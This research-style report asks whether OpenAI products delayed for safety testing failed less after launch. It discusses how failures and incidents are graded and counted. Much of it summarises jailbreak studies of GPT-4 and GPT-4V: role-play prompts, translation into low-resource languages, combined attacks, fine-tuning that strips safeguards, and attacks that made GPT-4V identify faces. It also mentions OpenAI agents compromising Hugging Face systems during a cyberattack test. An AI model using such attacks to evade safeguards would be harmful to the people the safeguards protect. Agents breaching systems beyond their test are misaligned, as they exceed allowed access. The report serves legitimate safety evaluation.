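# Failures after launch in AI products that were delayed for safety testing

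## Which launches were delayed for safety, and what counts as a failure

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their products for dangerous behaviour before release, and sometimes postpone a launch to test for longer. OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, has linked the timing of seven launches to safety work: GPT-4, the language model it put into ChatGPT in 2023; GPT-4V, which let GPT-4 read images; Advanced Voice Mode, for spoken conversation; the video generator Sora; gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run; and the later models GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. All seven products still had faults. The question is whether delayed products did better than those released without a delay, and by enough to justify the delay. To answer it, we first need to establish which launches were actually delayed for safety and what counts as a failure, and OpenAI's own statements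 are not enough to establish either.

### The vocabulary of safety testing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. It can involve a few specialists typing questions or a very large automated search. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), outside experts attacked GPT-5.6 by hand, and the company used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on automated red teaming to search for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards ought to refuse, and a universal one works across many prompts.

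Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a given test that get past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. If every request a model did not refuse counts as a successful attack, the attack success rates were 8.5 percent for Astra and 41 percent for Sol.

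An attack success rate measures one set of attacks against one layer of protection. OpenAI runs separate filters and account monitoring in addition to the model's own refusals, so an attacker who gets past the model may still fail. But attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but two studies that allow different numbers of tries can still report very different rates for the same model.

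Developers publish these results in a system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, known risks and safeguards at launch. The card helps in judging a delay mainly because it is a dated record of what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

### A rule for deciding that a launch waited for safety

This report counts a launch as delayed for safety if there was a finished model or an announced date, the release came later, and the developer or a government gave safety as a reason. The stated reason is the least reliable of these criteria, because a company whose product is late for other reasons has an incentive to cite safety, and outsiders rarely see the internal schedule. Rival explanations should therefore appear alongside the official ones.

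| Product | Ready or promised date | Release date | Stated safety reason | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | Red teaming and training for safer behaviour | Ordinary fine-tuning and product work |
| GPT-4V | Training finished 2022; shown 14 March 2023 | From 25 September 2023 | Privacy, above all the recognition of faces | Computing capacity |
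| Advanced Voice Mode | Late June 2024, for a test group | 30 July 2024 for the test group; from 24 September for paying users | Detecting and refusing certain content | User experience; capacity for millions of users |
| Sora | Shown 15 February 2024, no date promised | 9 December 2024, outside the EU and UK | Red teaming; impersonation and other misuse | Computing capacity; a faster version of the model |
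| gpt-oss | Week of 14 July 2025 | 5 August 2025 | More safety tests; review of high-risk areas | Possibly research work, the reason for an earlier postponement |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | US government concern about cyberattacks | Unsettled government procedure |
| GPT-6 Astra | No date announced; slowdown made public 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, selected organisations first | Possible "Critical" cyberattack capability | Securing OpenAI's own research systems |

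Advanced Voice Mode fits the rule well because OpenAI had a launch date, missed it and explained why. In its post of 25 June 2024, which Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* reproduced, the company said it needed one more month to improve the refusal of certain content, the user experience and its infrastructure. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the new plan was a gradual rollout from late July, reaching all Plus subscribers in the autumn. The safety delay was therefore at most a month, since an unknown part of that time went into keeping the service fast.

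Safety was the only reason OpenAI gave for the second delay of gpt-oss. In July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model would miss its planned launch the following week because the company needed to run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted a post by OpenAI's Aidan Clark saying "This one can't be deprecated", because anyone who has downloaded a model can keep it. The delay lasted about three weeks. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* noted that the model had already been postponed once; Altman had attributed that delay to an unexpected research result.

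Two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the reason was that the model was similar in capability to Mythos, from the rival developer Anthropic. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps good tools from the people who need them. Testing continued during the 13-day preview. Fortune (2026) reported that human testers would carry on for two more weeks, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also ran tests. A White House official said OpenAI had never needed permission, so responsibility for the delay is disputed, but the delay meets the rule either way.

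Astra is a borderline case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold in its own risk framework for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided. But the release date was already unclear, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* noted, so the 27 days from the announcement to launch don't measure how much time safety work added. Some of the slowdown also came from a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training, after its agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyberattack test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used the pause to harden its research environment.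 That work protects against accidents inside OpenAI but may do little for users of the finished product.

Even the release date needs qualification. OpenAI described 3 September as the day of release in its *Safety overview* (2026), while Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first and paying users "in the coming days". A staged release, in which a product opens to a small group and access widens as results come in, makes testing harder to separate from launch. Any count of days since launch should therefore state which stage it starts from.

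It is harder to tell how much of Sora's ten-month delay was for safety. OpenAI showed the model in February 2024 and promised safety work before any release, without naming a date. Kevin Weil, then its head of product, later listed three obstacles: improving the model, getting safety and impersonation right, and finding enough computing power. The version that went on sale in December was new and faster, so part of the wait was for a product that did not exist in February.

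GPT-4 is probably the most cited case. Accounts of the safety work before its launch range from six to eight months, but sceptics raise the serious objection that turning the raw model into a product took that long anyway. A freshly trained language model only continues text. Developers make it follow instructions through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. The same training makes the model more useful and teaches it what to refuse. On this view, the red teaming ran alongside work that OpenAI had to do regardless and delayed the launch very little.

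OpenAI had tuned versions of GPT-4 months before the launch, but they were much worse than the final model on most dimensions, so a company that cared only about quality might also have waited. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already running on GPT-4 in February 2023, five weeks before the official release. OpenAI has not said when it would have launched GPT-4 with no safety work. The safety delay was about two months if that date was January 2023, and zero if it was March. It seems safest to treat the seven months from August to March as an upper limit, and to say only that GPT-4 was tested a lot, not that testing delayed it. The same doubt applies to GPT-4V, for which a shortage of computing capacity is another possible cause of delay.

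The best-documented delays (voice mode, gpt-oss and GPT-5.6) lasted between 13 days and about a month. For the waits of half a year or more, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much was due to caution. Both facts limit any estimate of what a month of testing achieves.

### Delays that come from regional law

Some products are delayed only in some regions. Sora was still unavailable in the European Union and the United Kingdom weeks after its launch elsewhere, according to a critical commentary in Fortune (2025). *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the fullest count of such cases. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and for the UK the figure was 7 percent. Those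 percentages equal roughly 41 and 26 cases, so the dataset's total of 68 seems to count the two regions separately.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as limited computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Features using images, sound or video faced more difficulty than text features. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026) that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation was the primary cause (*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). The attributions rely on public sources, and companies have some reason to blame laws they dislike.

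These regional delays do not belong with the seven in the table, because the model is already public elsewhere, where its faults can surface from the first day, and the company spends the wait on legal compliance. Europeans got the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 71 days after Americans. They may have received a better-patched product, but only because American use had already exposed some of its faults. Although a government was also involved in the GPT-5.6 delay, that case is different because the restriction was about dangerous capability and held back the general release everywhere.

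### Grading a failure

A count of failures alone would treat a rude answer the same as a death. Comparing launches requires recording five things about each failure: how severe it was, whether it harmed anyone, how soon it surfaced, how many people were using the product, and what the developer knew about it.

The system card usually shows what the developer knew before launch. A known failure is a fault that the developer found and disclosed before launch but that remained in the released product. A missed failure is a fault in something the developer had tested and reported as under control. An untested failure is a fault of a kind the developer did not test for. Extra time helps with each in a different way. The developer did not need more testing to find a known failure, but might have used the time to fix it. Running the same tests for longer might well have caught a missed failure.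 More time would have helped with an untested failure only if someone had thought of a new test.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of harm involving AI, bases its entry rules on the difference between a fault that researchers demonstrate and one that hurts somebody. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) compares this to the difference between a vulnerability and a breach in computer security. Under the current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a chatbot's wrong answer is usually not an incident if nobody relies on it. A near harm counts if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a scam that uses a clone of a relative's voice qualifies if a bank clerk stops the victim from paying, but a robot that detects its own fault and shuts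 down generally doesn't. Other definitions differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes any event that could have led to harm, and notes that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025.

The number of days from launch to first report is an unreliable measure of how easy a fault was to find, because a fault may surface early only because many people use the product. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. On average, ten testers making a hundred attempts each per day would need about a thousand days to find it, while a million people using the product once a day would find it on the first. A fault reported on the second day might therefore have escaped another week of testing. The date of the event and the date of the first report both need recording, because news of a harm can come later than the harm itself, a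 gap the AI Incident Database displays as a "reporting lag".

For severity, four steps are enough:

1. Nobody was affected; the fault appeared only in a test or demonstration.
2. Somebody suffered distress, inconvenience or a small loss they could recover.
3. Somebody suffered an injury that needed treatment, a large financial loss or lasting damage to their reputation.
4. Somebody died, or many people suffered serious harm.

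There are finer scales, such as the one in an MIT tracker that uses a language model to score each AIID entry across ten categories of harm. Each product here has only a handful of failures, so that much detail would mostly add noise.

Exposure is how many people use a product and how often. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define it as the opportunity for harm to occur. They use raw incident counts as a lower bound on harm, but warn that counts alone cannot show whether a system is more harmful or just more widely used. Companies publish little about usage, so exposure is usually estimated from user surveys, web traffic and occasional company statements.

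### What the incident databases record

Public incident databases are the obvious place to look up failures, and two dominate. The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents at the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study. Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors group reports of the same event into one entry. Most submissions came from a small group, with 123 named contributors sending in 4,932 of the 5,866.

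The other is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor is almost entirely automated. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The monitor is likely to record articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, so it can count a scandal that stays in the news several times.

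The monitor has an entry for the postponement of gpt-oss, OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The classifier attached 18 articles to it, including one about how much water AI systems consume, and labelled the delay an AI hazard because the unreleased model might one day do harm. A tally of hazards by company would therefore count the delay against OpenAI.

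Both databases depend on the press. An event enters only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to AI, records it and passes it to a reporter or an editor, and at each of these stages dramatic, English-language cases about famous products have the better chance. The number of reported incidents is roughly the product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that somebody reports

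Only harm per use measures a product's safety. If a delayed product causes half as much harm per use as a rushed one but is used ten times as often, it will produce five times as many incidents, even if both get the same press coverage.

Mengesha and colleagues studied chatbot conversations in the United States in which people sought support over suicide or self-harm. AIID entries in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of conversations that went wrong in this way rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but all conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60 to 33 percent. The entries alone would have suggested that chatbots were getting worse at handling these conversations, when they appeared to be improving. The estimates extrapolate OpenAI's figures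 to the whole market, however, and the study's own simulation gave only 58.6 percent weight to the conclusion that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell.

Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 paper on AI insurance, describes how public excitement about AI brings more reports to the AIID, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. The paper suggests, as a guess, that underreporting has the larger effect. An OECD analysis found that reported incidents were rising in number but stayed stable as a share of all AI news, as one would expect if the count largely follows coverage.

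Two of these distortions affect the record on delayed launches. First, all seven products in the table come from OpenAI, which is watched more closely than almost any other developer. *Whose Risks Count?*, a 2026 study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, and warns that the databases overrepresent large English-speaking developers. A smaller company's rushed product could fail more often but appear in fewer reports. Second, slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event to report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 study of incidents involving children. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety for a voice assistant that people may become attached to.

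The databases are still good for finding cases and establishing that something happened. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used the AIID this way in *From Incidents to Insights* and avoided claims about how common any kind of harm is.

### One invented failure, graded

Suppose a company makes an assistant that reads medicine labels from photographs. It promises to launch the product on 1 March, announces that it needs more safety tests, and releases it on 12 April, a safety delay of at most six weeks. The company reports in the system card that the assistant misread the dose on two of the 500 labels that testers photographed, and says it considers dosing errors under control. On 30 April pharmacists publish a test in which the assistant got the dose wrong on 22 of 200 labels photographed in dim light. On 20 May a newspaper reports that a man took a double dose on the assistant's advice and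 spent a night in hospital.

The misread label is a missed failure because the company had tested label reading and declared it under control. It would be a known failure if the system card had warned that the assistant misreads labels in poor light, and an untested one if nobody had tested medicine labels. The company could argue that misreading in dim light is a separate fault that it never claimed to cover, and graders will sometimes disagree about this. The fairest guide is the wording of the system card, so a general assurance about dosing also covers labels read in a dim kitchen.

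The first report, 18 days after launch, described a fault that researchers had demonstrated, with a severity of 1. The newspaper story on day 38 reported that the same fault had caused real-world harm, which raised the severity to 3. This still counts as one failure, and a lawsuit over the same hospital stay would not add another.

To illustrate exposure, suppose a million people use the assistant and each photographs one label a week. By 20 May they have made about 5.4 million readings, with one reported injury. A rival that launched on the same day without extra testing has 100,000 users with the same habits, and also has one reported injury. The raw counts are equal, but the rival's rate per reading is ten times as high. Two injuries are still weak evidence that the rival is more dangerous. If the two products were equally dangerous and the press covered them equally, the smaller one would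 have at least one of the two injuries about 17 percent of the time by chance.

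## GPT-4: jailbreaks after six months of testing

OpenAI did a great deal of safety work on GPT-4 in the seven months between its training and its release, though not all of that time necessarily counts as a safety delay. A student still published a jailbreak within days of the launch.

### What OpenAI did before the launch

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the system card, says the company spent six months on safety work and had started some of it earlier. In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to attack the model. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. Some asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about weapons, and found that the model could save several hours of research. OpenAI used the experts' findings to create new training data, for example to make the model refuse requests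 about synthesising dangerous chemicals.

The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and versions with unfinished safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, never had access to the final model. OpenAI's staff attacked the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, although they had tested similar versions earlier. Most of the six months therefore seems to have gone into finding faults and retraining, and rather little into checking the finished product.

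OpenAI began the retraining with human feedback, telling its raters to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. The resulting model still answered some harmful requests and refused some innocent ones, so the company added what it calls rule-based reward models. A copy of GPT-4 uses the request and a written rubric to classify the answer as, for example, a clear refusal, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or an acceptable reply. Training then gives extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, because a model rewarded only for refusals could score perfectly by refusing everything.

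OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, which added training examples near the boundary between forbidden and allowed requests. It asked labelers to try to bypass the safeguards, then trained on the results.

### What the 82 percent figure measures

After six months of testing, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this by giving both models difficult prompts that sought unsafe or sensitive answers and counting how often each behaved incorrectly.

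OpenAI's 82% figure is a reduction relative to GPT-3.5, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 20 of every 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 would have answered between three and four. The figure is also an average over prompts that OpenAI chose, so it indicates fairly well what happens when somebody simply asks for something forbidden. It is less useful for predicting what a determined person can get, because that person will discard attacks that fail and reuse one that works.

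OpenAI itself disclosed that it had designed and tested the safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view, and had not robustly tested them in other languages. The system card did not cover custom fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data. Most of the outside experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably affected what they looked for.

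The GPT-4 System Card stated that the model "can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks and exploits". It included examples of attacks using hostile system messages, the instructions a developer writes to set a model's behaviour before a conversation starts. It also stated that training on the labelers' attacks had not fully solved the problem. Jailbreaks as a class were therefore a known failure, which OpenAI planned to contain by monitoring use, banning repeat offenders and updating the model quickly.

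### The first weeks

The first widely reported jailbreak came from Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, who posted a demonstration on Twitter of GPT-4 producing instructions for hacking a computer. VentureBeat dated it to one day after launch in its headline but "within days" in the article. Albert told Vice that GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than earlier models and that role play, in which the user asks the model to speak as a character without rules, no longer worked. Later measurements contradict his claim about role play.

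By 8 April, when Metz (2023) profiled Albert and other hobbyists for Bloomberg, jailbreaking had become a pastime that some compared to a video game. Users of the prompt-sharing site Jailbreak Chat voted for the best prompts. On 13 April, researchers took four of the top-ranked prompts for a systematic test, and the most effective of the four was a role-play prompt.

These demonstrations score 1 for severity because nobody was harmed. They came early partly because far more people were trying to break GPT-4 after launch than the 50 or so experts who had tried before.

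### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) collected those prompts. In *Jailbroken*, they proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work.

One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims usually agree. An attacker can frame a request so that they don't, and a refusal then goes against what the rest of the training rewards. The conflict is visible in the formula behind InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 appears to follow. In simplified form, training maximises

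raters' reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. While either is above zero, training can give up some of the raters' reward, including the reward for refusing, in exchange for staying close to the older model or predicting text well.

The other cause is mismatched generalization. A model learns many languages and text formats from an enormous body of writing, while its safety training covers a much smaller range. It can therefore understand some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. The gap can grow as models improve. GPT-4 could follow instructions in one text encoding that GPT-3.5 mostly failed to understand, which made it vulnerable to an attack that didn't work on GPT-3.5.

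Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. Half the requests came from GPT-4's own report and half from red teaming at Anthropic, so the developers already knew about them. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 when asked directly. The most successful attack, which combined simpler ones, got answers to 94 percent, and for each request, at least one of 28 attacks worked. The team then tried the three best attacks on 317 new requests that GPT-4 had refused when asked directly, and at least one of the three worked on 96 percent of them. An attack using a hostile system message, the kind OpenAI had disclosed in the system card, worked on 53 percent of the original 32.

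The 82 percent figure does not reflect the gap between one request in 32 and all 32. Both results are for the same model, and they differ only in how persistent the person asking was.

The evidence for the two causes is good but indirect. When the researchers replaced the key part of two attacks with a harmless equivalent, success fell from 22 to 6 percent and from 25 percent to zero, as competing objectives would predict. But they could not inspect GPT-4's internals or its training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a prominent hypothesis and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. The 100 percent result assumes that an attacker can try up to 28 methods on each request without OpenAI noticing and closing the account.

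### Languages that the testers had skipped

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested mismatched generalization in an area where OpenAI had admitted to a gap. A low-resource language has little digital text to train on. The team used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand.

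In English, GPT-4 complied with five of the 520 requests, just under 1 percent. The rate was 53 percent in Zulu, 43 percent in Scots Gaelic, 29 percent in Hmong and 16 percent in Guarani. The study's combined figure of 79 percent counts a request as successful if GPT-4 complied in any of those four languages. The combined rate for four high-resource languages was 11 percent. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found a similarly small effect in languages with more training data, with unsafe answers rising from 1 percent in English to 5 percent in Thai when the requests included no added jailbreak.

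If success in each of the four languages had been independent of the others, the combined rate would have been about 84 percent. The actual rate was 79 percent, so a request that failed in one language was only slightly more likely to fail in the next. The lower rates for Hmong and Guarani do not indicate better safeguards. GPT-4 refused only 5 percent of the Hmong requests, and two thirds of its replies to them were too confused to classify.

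How much use the answers were is in dispute. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. They argue that researchers often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, and propose a stricter score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings also run from 0 to 1, so a willing but useless answer scores zero. By this measure, most of the 37 jailbreaks tested did much worse than their inventors had reported. Methods that were better at overcoming refusals also tended to make a model less competent, even at harmless multiple-choice questions.

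Yong and colleagues had already noticed that the English role-play prompt produced more detailed answers than translation did. The 79 percent is probably best read as the rate at which the safeguard failed to engage, and as an upper limit on how often an attacker got real help. The objection is weaker for an attacker who keeps trying different methods. When Souly and colleagues took the best result from their 37 methods for each request, the average score on GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, was 0.95 out of 1.

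### How long a jailbreak stayed usable

Three studies happened to test the same role-play prompt, the most popular on Jailbreak Chat, so their results give a rough estimate of how quickly it became less effective on GPT-4. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) is the most useful because it tested the March and June versions on the same 100 sensitive questions.

| Study | GPT-4 version | Requests | Success of the role-play prompt |
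|---|---|---|---|
| *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* | March 2023 | 100 | 78% |
| Wei and colleagues | Early GPT-4 | 32 | 75% |
| Wei and colleagues | Early GPT-4 | 317 | 86% |
| *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* | June 2023 | 100 | 31% |
| Yong and colleagues | June 2023 | 520 | 56% |

The two results for June differ a lot, presumably because the questions and the grading differed. Together, the figures suggest that the prompt lost between a quarter and three fifths of its effectiveness in three months. The prompt still ranked first on the site on 12 September, half a year after launch.

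Simpler attacks became less effective sooner. One that used a text encoding worked on 34 percent of requests in tests by Wei and colleagues and on 0.2 percent in tests by Yong and colleagues. The test sets were different, but a drop that large probably reflects a fix. GPT-4 also became stricter with people who used no trick, answering 21 of the 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June, after three months of post-launch updates.

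*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the widest survey of jailbreaks in circulation, collected 1,405 prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The March version of GPT-4 answered questions about illegal activity 1 percent of the time when they were asked plainly and 54 percent of the time with an average prompt from the collection. Five prompts worked at least 95 percent of the time on both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time.

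Shen and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5 for changes over time. The average success rate of the main prompts fell slightly between March and June 2023, from 69 to 67 percent, and then dropped to 10 percent in November. The November model refused even simple arithmetic when the question came wrapped in one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that the new safeguard responded mainly to the prompts themselves and little to what they asked for. Small changes to the wording raised the best success rate from 48 percent back to 86 percent.

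### What more months would have caught

The clearest case is the language gap, which extra months of the same testing would probably have missed. OpenAI's experts worked mostly in English, and more English testing would have confirmed that GPT-4 refused plain English requests well, which the company already knew. Testing other languages would have been cheap. Google charged two US cents to translate a thousand characters, so if the 520 requests averaged 80 characters, translating them all into 12 languages would have cost about $10, before the larger job of labelling the answers. OpenAI had come close to predicting this failure in a footnote but hadn't tested for it, and a week spent doing so would have been worth more than several more months of the existing programme.

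*We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, reported that customers could accidentally remove GPT-4's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further) on harmless data. Questioning the standard chatbot would not have exposed this fault, because it arises in a service for developers.

It is less clear whether a longer delay would have helped against the role-play prompts. OpenAI made the most popular one considerably less effective in three months, and might have done so before launch if it had waited. But after the launch, the public was writing the prompts, ranking them by votes and posting them where OpenAI could read them. A closed group of testers would have had to invent them first. A longer delay might have produced part of that improvement, but nobody has measured how much.

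Combined attacks are the hardest to eliminate through testing. Ten simple techniques can be used alone or together in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1), not counting changes in wording. For example, Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. Yet at least one other attack worked for each of their 32 requests. They concluded that neither more data nor larger models would fix the two underlying causes, and that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

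OpenAI looked into waiting longer because of how the launch might affect competition between AI developers. Forecasters it consulted predicted that another six months' delay would reduce the pressure to race. If they were right, the delay would have had this benefit even if further testing found no faults.

### What changed in later models

Translating a harmful request mostly no longer works as a jailbreak on its own. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried 47 harmful requests in English and four African languages on seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Only the Chinese model DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10 percent of the time in any language. Developers seem to have largely closed this gap, so the claim that more training can't fix mismatched generalization looks too strong in this case.

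The same researchers got different results when they replayed 55 conversations that each spread a harmful aim over several messages. In English, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 53 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are inflated because all 55 conversations came from a collection of jailbreaks that had already succeeded elsewhere. The average for Afrikaans rose from 69 to 89 percent when native speakers corrected the machine translation and adapted to the model's replies, so a skilled human attacker still had a clear advantage over a script.

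These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well resist better. The refusal rate OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra covers only cyberattacks and is not comparable with the results of any of the GPT-4 studies. Researchers still use the older explanation, mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from it and tests whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

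## GPT-4V: face identification and location privacy

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could read images, but it did not start releasing the feature, called GPT-4V, until 25 September. Much of the wait was due to the risk that people might use it to identify strangers from photographs. A shortage of computing capacity may also have contributed, so the safety delay was at most about six months. GPT-4V is the clearest test of a safety delay because OpenAI published figures on the identification risk at launch and outside researchers tested it within four weeks.

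### How OpenAI used the six months

In July 2023 The New York Times reported (in an article reprinted by Deccan Herald) that the unreleased version could recognise public figures. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said it mainly recognised people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. It could identify Sam Altman but not his employees. Face-search tools such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people. Still, a chatbot that identified people by their faces would have gone beyond what large American technology companies considered acceptable, and might have broken laws in Illinois and Europe that require consent for the use of biometric data. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* illustrates the danger with a man who photographs a woman after she turns him down in a bar, finds out who she is and appears at her home the next day.

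The model was already trained, so the six months went into trials and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the trials began with Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers tried Be My AI, an assistant in the app that describes users' photographs. By September there were 16,000 testers, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. If the earlier testers made requests at the same rate per person, most of the pilot's requests came in its last few weeks.

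Over a thousand alpha testers used GPT-4V for three months. OpenAI analysed some of their July and August traffic to learn how they used it to identify people, get medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. A fifth of the sampled prompts were general questions about an image, including "who is this?"

Most of these people were trying to use the product, so they were well placed to find faults that appear in ordinary use. One tester said the assistant had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. Another told The New York Times that it had invented buttons on a remote control. OpenAI made such errors less common during the pilot but could not eliminate them, and Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the assistant for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study based on interviews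 with 14 visually impaired users, found that the assistant still invented details and misread social situations and people's identities.

OpenAI also asked outside experts to attack the model and reported their findings in six areas. These included medical advice, stereotyping and hateful content, but not identifying people.

### OpenAI's figures and the outside test

At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V refused more than 98 percent of requests to identify a person, and that it identified people with 0 percent accuracy. The company tested this on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and used its own employees to stand in for private individuals.

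OpenAI describes its accuracy tests as multiple-choice questions with five options, so random guessing would score about 20 percent. A model that scores 0 percent is presumably declining to answer, and it may still be able to recognise the faces.

*Jailbreaking GPT-4V via Self-Adversarial Attacks with System Prompts* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that GPT-4V could be made to identify real people in photographs. The researchers, led by two visiting students, finished their experiments before 20 October, less than four weeks after the launch. They showed the model 100 photographs of celebrities, tried four kinds of request in three languages, and recorded how often it gave any real person's name and how often the name was right.

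| Request | English: any name / right name | Chinese: any name / right name | Thai: any name / right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Simple attack | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Automated attack | 59% / 52% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Automated attack, improved by hand | 99% / 95% | 82% / 65% | 54% / 31% |

The safeguard was weakest in English, whereas GPT-4's text safeguards had been weakest in languages with little training data. This is probably because the researchers developed their attacks in English, and translating the attacks may have made them less persuasive.

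More than 40% of the names GPT-4V gave in Thai were wrong. Wrong names are a separate privacy problem because they can harm someone who isn't in the photograph. Agarwal had warned in July that the model might invent a name for someone who was almost famous.

### Why both sets of numbers can be true

The two tests agree on plain requests. If GPT-4V named nobody in 100 photographs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, which is consistent with OpenAI's reported refusal rate of more than 98 percent. The choice of photographs probably doesn't explain the gap on the other requests, since both teams took at least some of their photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures.

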